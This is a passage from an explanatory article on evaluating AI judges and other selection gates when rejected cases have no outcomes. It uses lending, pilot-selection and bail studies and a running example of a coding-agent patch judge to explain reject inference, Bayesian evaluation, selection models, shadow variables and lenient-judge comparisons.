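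The lender could have achieved most of the possible improvement without individual labels. If it had known only what share of all applicants were bad, it could have moved its cutoff and raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6%. Similarly, the patch company could calculate the judge's recall if it knew just one more number, the share of rejected patches that would work. That share should be much easier to estimate than 4,000 separate outcomes.

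### A lender that approved some loans without scoring

Kozodoi and colleagues had a smaller sample of the same kind, but with a modern scorecard and far more information about each applicant. The data came from Monedo, an online lender where several of them worked at the time, and covered small loans to customers in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047 based on their scores. It approved another 1,967 at random, without scoring them, to see how the whole pool would repay. In that random sample, 66% fell at least three consecutive months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the applicants accepted by score.

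These figures are not quite consistent. Even if every rejected applicant in the data had defaulted, the bad rate across the accepted and rejected groups combined would have been only 58%. The rejected records are probably incomplete, since the paper gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%, while the data imply almost 70%. This matters for any method that relies on the proportions of accepted and rejected cases, but it doesn't undermine the random sample.

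The researchers trained scorecards with each method and tested them all on the random sample. The last column gives the average bad rate among the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, as ranked by each scorecard.

| Training method | AUROC | Bad rate among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejects bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard-cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
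| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Cautious self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling all rejects as bad made the results much worse. Three other methods hardly changed them, and the cautious form of self-learning produced a modest but consistent gain. Labelling few rejects seems to have been important to that gain. In the researchers' simulations, the best versions of self-learning labelled only about 3% to 9% of rejects. Labelling every reject made the training data resemble the whole population, but errors in the added labels cancelled much or all of the benefit.

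Ehrhardt and colleagues found even less benefit from inferring the missing outcomes. They took three groups of customers financed by Crédit Agricole's consumer-lending arm, pretended that a stricter lender had rejected some of them, and compared inference methods at several levels of strictness. No method was consistently better than ignoring the rejects. Their test covers a narrower range of applicants than Monedo's, because every customer in it had already passed a real lender's screening.

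### Bayesian evaluation

Kozodoi and colleagues had much more success with a second method, which leaves the scorecard alone and estimates how well it will perform. They call it Bayesian evaluation. It needs a *prior* for each rejected case, which is an estimated probability that the case would have turned out well. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. For each rejected case, draw a good or bad label at random, using that case's prior.
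2. Combine these invented labels with the real outcomes of accepted cases.
3. Calculate the performance measure on the combined set.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and average the results until the average settles.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the priors for the patch company's 4,000 rejected patches, the expected number of false rejects is their sum, and the estimate of recall is approximately

5,700 / (5,700 + Σpᵢ).

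The random draws are useful for measures such as AUROC, which depend on how all the cases rank against each other, but are unnecessary for a measure as simple as recall.

The researchers first tried the method on simulated applicants, 70% of whom were bad, with a lender that accepted 15%. Among the applicants the scorecard ranked as safest, the bad rate appeared to be 1.4% when measured on accepted applicants, but was about 21% on a representative sample. Part of this gap arises because the measure takes the safest 20% to 40% of whichever sample it is given, and 20% to 40% of the accepted applicants is only 3% to 6% of all applicants. The lender was in effect using results from its best customers to predict what would happen if it lent much more widely. A company makes a similar mistake if it uses the success rate of patches scoring above 90 to decide whether to lower its threshold to 50.

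Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error in the estimated bad rate from 0.201 to 0.093. On Monedo's data it did better still. The researchers compared each method's estimates with the scorecard's real performance on the randomly approved loans:

| Evaluation method | Error in AUROC | Error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust estimator | – | 0.117 |
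| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.013 |

The doubly robust estimator, which evaluates one decision rule using logs from another, can't produce an AUROC. *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, estimates that better training would raise a lender's return per dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and better evaluation by up to 5.76.

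This is the strongest evidence that inferred outcomes can show how well a decision rule performs. Monedo is also a fairly good parallel for an automated gate, because software made its approval decisions and staff had little opportunity to act on unrecorded information. But the evidence comes from one lender, which recorded 2,409 facts about each applicant. The gains were smaller when the researchers repeated the test with fewer facts, and a company that logs little beyond a judge's score has very few.

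### Where the prior comes from

Bayesian evaluation never updates the prior for a rejected case, because the case produces no outcome. The result therefore depends on where the prior comes from. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend using the scores the lender gave rejected applicants at the time, or rescoring those applicants with a model the lender has used for approvals. In their simulations, they took the prior from the scorecard they were testing, after statistically adjusting its probabilities.

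If a model's unadjusted predictions serve as the prior, the inferred outcomes will match those predictions on average. For example, if the model gives a group of rejected patches a 10% chance of working, about 10% of them will "work" in each simulated data set. The model will therefore look perfectly calibrated on rejected cases even if it isn't. Adding these cases can still improve an estimate, because an evaluation on accepted cases alone leaves out the risky ones. These two effects probably explain why the method halved the error in the simulation but left a substantial error.

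The patch company could use its judge's scores as the prior. Suppose the rejected patches' scores average 45. If that means 45% of them were good, there were 1,800 false rejects. But the outcomes of merged patches showed that scores in the seventies are about 14 points too low. If scores below the threshold are too low by the same amount, the number rises to 2,360.

| Source of the inferred outcomes | False rejects | Estimated recall |
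|---|---|---|
| Label all rejects bad | 0 | 100% |
| Hard cutoff from the merged-patch trend | 1,500 | 79% |
| Judge's scores as the prior | 1,800 | 76% |
| Judge's scores raised by 14 points | 2,360 | 71% |

All four estimates are consistent with the same log, and repeating the random draws doesn't reveal this uncertainty. With priors that average 45%, the recall estimate would vary by only about half a percentage point between draws, which might make the company far too confident in it. That variation comes from assigning labels at random, but the larger risk is that the priors are wrong.

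Kozodoi and colleagues tested bad priors by flipping some labels at random and shifting the overall level, and the method still beat ignoring the rejects. For the patch company, though, ignoring the rejects means reporting a recall of 100%. Almost any prior would improve on that, but the resulting estimate may still be too inaccurate for choosing a threshold.

### A second AI judge as the source of labels

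A company that distrusts its judge's scores might ask a second AI judge to review the 4,000 rejected patches and treat those verdicts as outcomes. Suppose it first tests the second judge on merged patches. The second judge approves 90% of those that worked and 10% of those that failed, which seems accurate enough.

Whether the plan works depends on how the two judges' mistakes are related. If the second judge has the same error rates on rejected patches, its verdicts can tell the two worlds of the previous section apart. In world A, where 400 of the rejected patches would work, it approves 720 of them. In world B, where 3,000 would work, it approves 2,800. The company can even correct for the known error rates. If the second judge approves a share r of the rejected patches, the share that would really work is

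q = (r − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1),

which gives 10% in world A and 75% in world B, both exactly right.

Now suppose the second judge is misled by the same things as the first. It approves 10% of the good patches that the first judge rejected and 10% of the bad ones, so it approves 400 patches in either world.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 93.4% | 65.5% |
| Estimate, same error rates as on merged patches | 88.8% | 67.1% |
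| The same estimate after correction | 93.4% | 65.5% |
| Estimate, errors shared with the first judge | 93.4% | 93.4% |

In the last row, the check is circular. The second judge's verdicts on rejected patches are unrelated to whether those patches work, so the company gets the same reassuring answer in both worlds. Correcting for the error rates makes matters worse, because the formula then gives q = 0 and a recall of 100%.

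The trial on merged patches couldn't have exposed this problem, because it left out the working patches that the first judge wrongly rejects. The 90% figure therefore measures the second judge only on patches that the first had judged correctly.

The two judges are most likely to share errors when the second is the same model with a different prompt, was trained on the first judge's verdicts, or reads the first judge's explanation before deciding. Training the second judge on the outcomes of merged patches doesn't remove the risk, because those outcomes contain no examples of false rejects. A model from another company may help, but two unrelated models can still make the same mistake if both see only the code and the bug description. A second judge is more useful if it has evidence the first one lacked, such as the result of running the patch.

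Disagreement between the judges is more informative than agreement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* similarly compares a model of the hotline workers' decisions with a model of outcomes. Where the two conflict on cases that the workers confidently rejected, one of them must be wrong. If a second judge approves 2,000 of the company's rejected patches, at least one judge is making many mistakes, and engineers should examine a sample of those patches. If it approves only 50, the first judge may be excellent, or both may be wrong about the same patches.

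## Statistical corrections that model the selection step

A selection model is a mathematical description of how the selection step distorted the evidence from accepted cases, which analysts use to try to reverse the distortion. Unlike the methods in the previous section, it does not fill in outcomes for the rejected cases. The oldest correction of this kind dates from 1903, and psychologists used it to choose American pilots in the Second World War.

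### Range restriction

A test can look useless when it is checked only on the people it selected. If an employer hires only applicants with high scores, their scores differ little and so reveal little about who does the job well. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. It affects the patch company too, because its merged patches all score between 70 and 100.

The standard correction starts from r, the correlation between score and outcome among accepted cases, and estimates what the correlation would be among all cases:

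r_full = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

Here u is the standard deviation of the scores among all cases divided by their standard deviation among accepted cases. With r = 0.20 and u = 2, the formula gives 0.40/√1.12, or 0.38.

The derivation assumes linearity, meaning that the average outcome rises with the score along the same straight line above and below the threshold. It also assumes equal variance, meaning that outcomes scatter around that line by the same amount at every score. The slope and scatter among accepted cases then apply to all cases. If the outcome has a variance of 1 among accepted cases, the line explains r² of it and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Widening the spread of scores by a factor of u raises the explained variance to r²u² and doesn't change the unexplained variance. The new correlation is the square root of the explained share of the total variance, which simplifies to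 the formula above.

The US Army Air Forces had a rare chance to see how large the effect can be. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) describes an experimental group of 1,036 men who entered pilot training regardless of their test results. Of these, 136 would have met the much stricter standard that applied by the end of the war. The table shows how well several tests and the nine-point overall pilot score predicted who would complete training.

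| Predictor | Correlation, all 1,036 men | Correlation, 136 qualified men |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pilot score | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would have dropped the mechanical principles and complex coordination tests, which were among the better ones. A team could make the same mistake with a judge's rubric, because the criteria that most affect which outputs pass may appear worthless when checked only on the outputs that passed.

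The experiment also allows a rough check of the formula. In a standard nine-point distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.96 overall and 0.76 among men scoring 7 to 9, so u is about 2.6. The correction raises 0.18 to 0.43, well short of the true 0.64. Recovering 0.64 would have required a correlation of 0.31 among the qualified men. There were only 136 of them, so chance could explain the gap, and the result doesn't refute the formula. It shows how imprecise a correction based on a small, heavily selected group can be.

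### Applying the correction to pass/fail outcomes

The formula suits outcomes on a continuous scale, but patches either work or fail. Thorndike had the same problem, since trainees either graduated or didn't. In tests on artificial data, the correction underestimated the true correlation, by as much as 20% in the most extreme case. Thorndike used a type of correlation that treats pass and fail as results above and below a cutoff on a hidden continuous scale. With ordinary correlations, the correction can overestimate the true correlation instead.

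In the patch example, if every merged patch scores the middle of its band, the merged patches' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and a correlation of 0.17 with success. If the standard deviation across all 10,000 patches is 24 points, u is 24/8 = 3 and the corrected correlation is 0.46.

The success rate falls by about half a percentage point for each point the score drops, according to the straight line fitted to the merged patches' results. If the rejected patches average a score of 45, the line implies that 75% of them would work. That is almost the same as world B from earlier, where the judge wrongly rejected 3,000 patches and the true correlation is only 0.34. The correction overestimates this correlation, even though the line is right, because its equal-variance assumption fails. A pass/fail outcome has a variance of 0.05 where 95% of patches work and 0.19 where 75% do.

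In world A, where only 400 of the rejected patches would work, success drops much faster below the threshold than the line predicts. The true correlation is at least 0.74, provided that the judge doesn't rank the rejected patches backwards. Both worlds produce the same log and therefore the same incorrect estimate of 0.46.

The choice of a straight line also matters a lot. The line and the logistic curve from the previous section both fit the merged patches reasonably well, but at a score of 54 the line predicts that 80% of patches would work, while the curve predicts 50%.

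Selection can also change the outcome measure. Thorndike suspected that as better men entered training, administrators under pressure to eliminate a standard share of them increasingly eliminated men for reasons other than flying ability. A company would have a similar problem if its engineers always rolled back the worst few patches of the week, however good that week's patches were. Whether a patch was recorded as a failure would then depend partly on the other patches that week, and no correction to the spread of the scores could remove that effect.

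### Overcorrection from the wrong spread

The formula gives a bad answer if u is wrong, even when its assumptions hold. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* how their field used wrong values of u for decades.

In some studies, employers test applicants, hire some of them and measure their performance later. These studies provide both standard deviations in u. But about 80% of studies test current employees, nearly all of whom were hired by some other route. Their scores on the new test usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so there is little restriction to correct. Reviews of the evidence nevertheless applied the large values of u from the first kind of study to both kinds.

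When Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates in 2022, the average correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for work-sample tests fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and structured interviews became the best single predictor at 0.42. Newer data explain some of the changes, but the researchers attribute many of them to earlier overcorrection for range restriction. They advise against correcting without a sound estimate of the restriction. A commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, calls this advice "sensational" and objects that most of the revised figures are basically uncorrected.

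This dispute largely doesn't arise with an AI judge, because the judge scores every output before rejecting any. The company can calculate u from its own log, as long as both standard deviations come from the same judge, period and mix of patches. Thorndike reports that the wartime psychologists sometimes used a theoretical spread larger than the real one, which probably made their corrected figures too high.

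The company may also want to know how well a second judge would predict outcomes, using patches that the first judge selected. Thorndike gives a formula for this indirect restriction. Let r₁₂ be the second judge's correlation with the outcome among merged patches, r₁₃ its correlation with the first judge, and r₂₃ the first judge's correlation with the outcome. Then

r_full = [r₁₂ + r₁₃r₂₃(u² − 1)] / √([1 + r₁₃²(u² − 1)][1 + r₂₃²(u² − 1)]),

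where u still refers to the first judge's scores. Suppose two candidate judges both have a correlation of 0.20 with success among merged patches. One correlates 0.50 with the first judge and the other doesn't correlate with it at all. With u = 3 and r₂₃ = 0.17, the formula gives 0.46 for the first candidate and 0.18 for the second. Almost all of that difference comes from agreement with the existing judge, on the assumption that the existing judge's scores remain informative below 70. A company that doubts its judge shouldn't use this formula to choose a replacement.

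### Heckman's two equations

Range-restriction formulas work only when the recorded scores account for the selection. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model for selection that also depends on things nobody recorded. It has two equations:

accepted if a + V > 0 (the selection equation),

outcome = b + U (the outcome equation).

The index a is a weighted sum of the recorded facts that influence acceptance, and b is a weighted sum of those that influence the outcome. V and U stand for all the unrecorded influences. For now, the outcome is continuous, such as the number of days a patch runs without trouble.

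Suppose an engineer notices a flaw that the log doesn't record. The flaw makes the patch less likely to be merged, which lowers V, and less likely to run well, which lowers U, so the two errors are correlated. Heckman's model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where V has a standard deviation of 1 and U has a standard deviation of σ.

A case is accepted only if V is greater than −a, so accepted cases have better than average values of V. For a normal distribution, that average is

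λ(a) = φ(a)/Φ(a),

which statisticians call the *inverse Mills ratio*. Φ(a) is the chance of acceptance, and φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a. Since U tends to move with V, the average outcome among accepted cases is

b + ρσλ(a).

The second term is the selection bias. Among rejected cases with the same records, the average outcome is b − ρσφ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)).

| Index a | Chance of acceptance | Average V if accepted (λ) | Average V if rejected |
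|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | −1.53 |

A patch that gets merged despite poor records probably had something unrecorded in its favour, so λ is large in the top row. In the bottom row, most patches are accepted, so the analyst learns little from an acceptance, but a rejection suggests that someone saw a serious problem.

The usual estimate takes two steps. The analyst first uses all cases, accepted and rejected, to model the chance of acceptance, and calculates λ for each accepted case. The analyst then regresses the accepted cases' outcomes on their records and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. If ρσ is zero, the accepted cases need no correction for unrecorded factors.

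For outcomes that are either good or bad, Banasik and Crook use a version called *bivariate probit with selection*. A patch works if b + U is greater than zero, and U now also has a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a patch gets merged and works is Φ₂(a, b; ρ), the probability that both conditions hold when the errors have correlation ρ. The analyst chooses the weights and ρ that make the recorded rejections, successes and failures most likely.

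### What identifies the correlation

Suppose a company merges half of a set of patches with identical records, and two thirds of the merged ones work. Two explanations fit this log perfectly. If ρ is 0, two thirds of the rejected patches would also work. But if ρ is 0.5 and half of all the patches would work, only one third of the rejected ones would.

When the same facts determine both a and b, comparing many kinds of patch doesn't easily separate the effect of λ from the direct effect of those facts on the outcome. Each kind has its own value of λ, but only the curvature of λ distinguishes the two effects, and λ is nearly straight. It is 0.80 at an index of 0 and 0.29 at an index of 1. Halfway between, it is 0.51, where a straight line would give 0.54. The estimate of ρ depends on small departures like this one, and their size and shape come from the assumption that the errors are normal.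 A different error distribution would imply a different curve and possibly a different estimate. The analyst can't tell from the accepted cases which distribution is right, because the relevant part of it belongs to the rejected cases.

The model can estimate ρ better with an *exclusion restriction*, which is the assumption that some recorded variable affects acceptance but affects the outcome only through acceptance. Suppose engineers can merge patches that the judge rejected, but in some weeks they are too busy to look at many. Patches with the same records are then less likely to be accepted in busy weeks than in quiet ones. If patches merged in busy weeks do better, that suggests engineers were picking the most promising ones, and the size of the difference helps to estimate ρ.

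No one can prove from the log that an exclusion restriction holds. A coding agent presumably doesn't write worse code because the engineers are busy, but busy engineers may be slower to notice that a merged patch has failed. Patches from busy weeks would then look better for a reason unrelated to selection. Differences in reviewer strictness can be used in the same way as busy weeks, and the next section examines them.

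### The correlated error for an AI judge

If a judge is fully logged and uses a fixed threshold, its recorded score determines the decision exactly, so V doesn't vary. Random variation between the judge's runs makes V vary, but independently of U. In both cases ρ is 0, and Heckman's model reduces to an ordinary extrapolation from merged patches to rejected ones. There is no bias from unrecorded factors for the model to remove, and it doesn't correct the lack of overlap.

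Banasik and Crook make the same point about a bank that follows its scoring rule precisely. They add that a selection model doesn't help even when the rule uses a variable missing from the outcome model. If a lender rejects everyone with a court judgment for debt, no accepted applicant has one, so the lender can't estimate how court judgments affect repayment. Similarly, if an AI judge rejects every patch to the login system, there are no outcomes from which to estimate how those patches would perform.

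Errors are correlated when the log omits flaws that influenced the judge. Heckman's model is then relevant, but if the company kept the code, rerunning the judge to fill in the missing scores is a better option.

Selection models are better suited to human overrides, because an engineer's private reasons can't be reproduced. Banasik and Crook identify overrides based on unrecorded information as the case where a selection model can improve on an ordinary one. For the patch company, the model would help only with the kinds of patch that engineers sometimes merge and sometimes pull. If they pull some patches scoring in the seventies and merge others, the model might estimate how the pulled ones would have done. If they never merge a patch scoring below 50, the model can only extrapolate to those patches.

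Banasik and Crook tested the model on the British lender that had accepted almost everyone, using their artificial acceptance rules. The estimated error correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.01, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Under the strictest rule, the AUROC among all applicants was 0.7844 with the selection model and 0.7842 without it. The share of applicants classified correctly fell from 70.1% to 69.8%.

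These results are weak evidence against using the model for human overrides. The researchers built the acceptance rule from recorded characteristics, so it reflected none of a loan officer's unrecorded knowledge. A correlation near zero was therefore roughly to be expected. For the same reason, the experiment is quite a good parallel for an automated judge.

In a further test, Banasik and Crook combined the selection model with reweighting. Under the strictest rule, the estimated correlation jumped to −0.99 and appeared statistically significant, but accuracy dropped to 56.8%, below the 66.6% from accepting every applicant. A lender without outcomes for its rejected applicants would have seen only the significant correlation, and might have taken it as proof that the correction was needed.

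### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable* reverses the exclusion restriction. It predicts the outcome but has no separate influence on acceptance. More precisely, if Z is the shadow variable and X is the other recorded information, then

P(D = 1 | Y, X, Z) = P(D = 1 | Y, X).

Once the true outcome and the other records are known, Z doesn't help predict the decision. Acceptance can still depend on the outcome itself, so the method is designed for outcomes that are missing not at random.

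Suppose the patch company runs a quick automatic check on all 10,000 patches and hides the results from the judge. The check passes 6,000 patches and flags 4,000.

| | Passed by check | Flagged by check |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Merged and worked | 3,900 | 1,800 |
| Merged and failed | 100 | 200 |

Now assume that the judge accepts the same share of working patches in both columns, and likewise the same share of failing ones. Call these shares R and A. R is the judge's recall. Dividing the merged patches of each type by their acceptance rate must give the total number of patches in each column:

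3,900/R + 100/A = 6,000,

1,800/R + 200/A = 4,000.

The solution is R = 75% and A = 12.5%, so the company has estimated its judge's recall without seeing the outcome of any rejected patch.

The result depends heavily on the assumption. Hiding the check from the judge doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, because both may react to the same thing, such as untidy code. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of working patches that pass the check but only 60% of working patches that the check flags. Its true recall is 74%, but the same method would report 86%.

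The second AI judge in the previous section depended on a similar assumption, so its verdict can serve as a shadow variable if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's.

A shadow variable must also predict the outcome reasonably well. Otherwise the two equations are nearly identical, and small chance differences in the data can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a much weaker check splits the patches into two groups of 5,000. In the first group, 2,865 patches are merged and work, and 148 are merged and fail. In the second, the numbers are 2,835 and 152. The estimated recall is 79.5%. If one of the 148 failures had occurred in the second group instead, the estimate would be 72%.

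### A bank's chosen shadow variable

*The price of a weak shadow variable* shows this happening in a 2013 study co-written by its author, Michael Bücker. The study analyzed applications to the German bank described earlier, which accepted 4,000 of 9,780. Of the 13 characteristics the bank recorded for each applicant, the study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable, because it showed the least influence on acceptance (p = 0.939).

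Bücker first reproduced the original results almost exactly, then checked whether time at an address predicted default, which the original study hadn't done. Among accepted applicants, it hardly helped predict repayment. Its contribution had a chi-square of 0.33, and the standard for a usable variable is 10. In Bücker's simulations, a variable unrelated to the outcome typically had a chi-square of about 0.4 or 0.5.

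No other characteristic would have worked. Four of the 13 showed no clear influence on acceptance, but the strongest of these scored only 3.0 as a predictor of repayment. The credit bureau score was the only one above 10, at 16.8, and it was also one of the strongest influences on the bank's decisions.

The 2013 study estimated that a good applicant's odds of acceptance were about 939 times those of a bad applicant with the same other characteristics. Bücker used the same data to calculate a range of plausible values, from 1.6 to about 630,000. Even this range may be too narrow, because the method used to calculate it isn't guaranteed to be reliable when the shadow variable is weak. The data suggest that the bank favoured good applicants for reasons beyond the recorded characteristics, but the strength of that preference is very uncertain.

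Overlap was also poor. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few accepted newcomers had to represent many rejected ones. One accepted applicant represented 307 people. After weighting under the 2013 model, the 4,000 accepted applicants provided about as much information as 154 equally weighted ones. Restricting the analysis to existing customers would have reduced the problem, but the bank presumably most needed to know about the new applicants it was rejecting.

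Bücker also examined what the bank could learn without a shadow variable by assuming a limit on hidden selection. The analysis covered nine scorecard coefficients for existing customers, all of which looked statistically significant among accepted applicants. If good applicants were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same records, only the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class was certain to keep its sign after allowing for sampling error.

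The result for shadow variables was the same in a much larger data set. The online lender Lending Club received 1,839,397 applications in 2014 and funded 223,102 of them. All six characteristics that Bücker tested clearly influenced acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of repayment, but it affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

Lending Club's threshold nearly concealed the fivefold difference between the credit score's influence on acceptance and its power to predict repayment. The lowest funded score was 662, and 66% of the declined applications were below it. When Bücker assumed that the score influenced acceptance along a smooth slope, the two seemed about equal. Dividing the scores into bands revealed the difference. Anyone looking for a shadow variable behind an AI judge's fixed threshold would also need to use bands instead of assuming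 a smooth slope.

The method can work when a good shadow variable exists. In Bücker's simulations, ignoring the missing outcomes produced a typical error of 0.50. With 8,000 cases and a shadow variable that tracked the hidden part of the outcome fairly well (a correlation of 0.5), the error fell to about 0.025. With 500 cases and a correlation of 0.05, one version of the method had an error of 0.73, which is worse than making no correction.

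### Why good selectors leave no shadow variable

Bücker proves that the failure in the lending data was systematic. Suppose a lender accepts applicants according to a score that predicts repayment as well as the lender's type of model allows. A characteristic can influence acceptance only through the score, and a shadow variable must not influence acceptance, so the score must ignore any characteristic used as one. Because the score is already as accurate as possible, ignoring the characteristic must not reduce its accuracy. The characteristic therefore adds nothing to the prediction of repayment, at least in any form the lender's model could use, which makes it useless as a shadow variable.

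A characteristic doesn't qualify as a shadow variable just because the lender uses only part of its predictive value. In a simulation, Bücker gradually moved a characteristic's effect on repayment into a form that the scorecard couldn't represent. For example, a scorecard that adds up straight-line effects can't represent a risk that is highest at both very low and very high values of a characteristic. Throughout the simulation, the part that the scorecard could use predicted repayment about 1.3 times as strongly as it influenced acceptance. Only the part that the scorecard couldn't represent at all could serve as a shadow variable.

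Bücker suggests three places to look for exceptions: effects that the selector's model can't represent, outcomes it wasn't built to predict, and populations that differ from the one it was trained on. Human overrides don't create a shadow variable, because they add further influences on acceptance.

The first exception is probably rarer with AI judges than with scorecards, because a language model reads the whole patch and can respond to complicated patterns that a simple scorecard would miss. The second is more promising, because many judges learn to predict human ratings or test results and so may ignore facts that matter only in production. The proof also assumes that any increase in the score raises the chance of acceptance. A fixed threshold doesn't strictly meet that condition, since many increases leave the decision unchanged, but a strongly predictive fact would still move some patches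 over the threshold.

The company can test an AI judge in a way that a lender can't test a loan officer, by changing a single fact in the input, rerunning the judge and seeing whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the judge isn't using that fact directly. But the fact might still be related to something the judge does use, as with the automatic check and the untidy code. If the company tries to remove that connection by including the judge's entire input in X, the fixed threshold again leaves no overlap.

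The most credible shadow variable for an AI judge is therefore a check that uses different evidence and makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's. The company can measure how well the check predicts the outcomes of merged patches, but it would need outcomes for some of the patches the judge rejected to confirm that the mistakes are unrelated.

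## Comparing strict and lenient judges

A lenient judge accepts some outputs that a strict one would reject, and those outputs then succeed or fail. If both judges receive the same mix of work, the lenient judge's outcomes reveal some of the strict judge's mistakes. Researchers first used this idea on bail decisions, because some courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others.

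### The marginal patches

Suppose the patch company sends each new patch at random either to its current judge or to a more lenient one. For every 100 patches that each judge receives, the results are:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Worked | 57 | 68 | 11 |
| Failed | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 40 | 20 | |

Random assignment makes the two groups of patches alike apart from chance. If the lenient judge also accepts everything that the strict judge would, the last column describes the *marginal* patches, which only the lenient judge accepts. Of those 20, 11 work. In general, if p is the share of patches a judge accepts and g is the share it accepts that also work, the success rate of the marginal patches is

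(g_lenient − g_strict) / (p_lenient − p_strict) = (0.68 − 0.57) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 55%.

Nobody knows how many of the bottom 20 patches would have worked, so the total that would work is between 68 and 88 of every 100. That puts the strict judge's recall between 65% (57/88) and 84% (57/68). With only its own log, we could place it anywhere from 59% to 100%. The new range rules out world A from earlier, where only a tenth of the rejected patches would have worked. World B, where three quarters of them would have worked, is still possible.

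The 55% is also the right figure for deciding whether to loosen the gate. The lenient judge's overall precision is 85%, but the extra patches it accepts include 9 failures for every 11 successes.

These estimates need a lot of data because calculating them involves subtracting one noisy figure from another. The margin of error on the 55% is about 6 percentage points either way with 5,000 patches per judge, and about 42 points with 100.

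### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* used differences in strictness to compare a predictive model with human decision-makers, even when the humans relied on information missing from the data. Its method, contraction, starts with the cases that the most lenient person accepted and lets the model reject more of them. To evaluate the model at an acceptance rate r:

1. Find the decision-maker with the highest acceptance rate. Call the number of cases this person decided N, and the number accepted A.
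2. Rank the A accepted cases by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest A − rN cases, which leaves rN.
4. Count the failures among the remaining cases and divide by N.
5. Compare the result with the failures per case of decision-makers who themselves accept a share r.

Suppose the company wants to know whether a candidate judge would do better than its strict judge at the same 60% acceptance rate. The lenient judge judged 5,000 patches and accepted 4,000. Contraction removes the 1,000 accepted patches that the candidate scores lowest. If 120 of the remaining 3,000 failed, the candidate's failure rate is 120/5,000, or 2.4%, against 3% for the strict judge.

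Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. Chen and colleagues call the method heuristic, and say the bail research that used it shows that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. But bail records contain no outcomes for detained defendants, so we can't use them to confirm that a model would do as well as contraction predicts.

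Simulations can provide that check. Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis (2020), in *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data*, simulated 50 decision-makers who each decided 100 cases, with acceptance rates between 10% and 90%. In the basic setting, contraction's estimates were close to the truth on average but varied considerably between data sets. The researchers attribute this variation to contraction's reliance on the most lenient decision-maker, who had only 100 cases. When no decision-maker accepted more than half of their cases, contraction couldn't evaluate a model that did. The researchers' own method, a Bayesian model of both the decisions and the outcomes, used every decision-maker's cases and gave steadier results. It could also evaluate models more lenient than any of the decision-makers, though less accurately. The simulated data came from equations much like those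 in the Bayesian model, which probably helped it.

Contraction needs a lenient decision-maker with many cases. It also needs random assignment, because otherwise that person's cases might have been easier. Its most easily overlooked assumption is that the model's judgement is similar enough to the lenient decision-maker's that it would reject everything that person rejected. The model chooses only among cases that person accepted, so it gets credit for avoiding risks that had already been screened out.

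With AI judges, the company can check this assumption by running the candidate on all 5,000 patches. Suppose the candidate accepts 3,000, including 100 that the lenient judge rejected. Of the 2,900 with outcomes, 110 failed. Depending on how the other 100 would have turned out, the candidate's precision is between 93.0% and 96.3%. The strict judge's 95% falls inside that range, so the company can't yet tell which judge is better, although contraction appeared to favour the candidate.

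### Differences in skill

The marginal calculation also assumes that the lenient judge accepts everything the strict one does, which economists call *monotonicity*. Human decision-makers often violate this assumption. Stevenson (2016) found that the bail magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery, while the one most lenient on robbery was strict on drug possession.

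Acceptance rates can also differ because one judge is more accurate. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a hypothetical example of judges who decide whether people were negligent. Of 1,000 people, 600 were negligent and 400 were not. The best judge finds 570 of the negligent people and 20 of the others liable. The worst judge finds 330 of the negligent people and 180 of the others liable. The best judge has the higher overall rate, 59% against 51%, but is much less likely to find someone liable who was not negligent.

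If these were AI judges accepting good and bad patches, the formula would give the marginal patches a success rate of 240/80, or 300%. That is obviously impossible, but smaller differences can produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose the patch company's strict judge accepts 10 working patches per hundred that the lenient judge rejects. The lenient judge must then accept 30 that the strict judge rejects, of which 21 work. The true success rate of those 30 patches is 70%, but the formula still gives 55%.

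The range for recall remains valid in this example because it depends on how many patches would work in total, and random assignment alone is enough to bound that number.

### Bounds from several decision-makers

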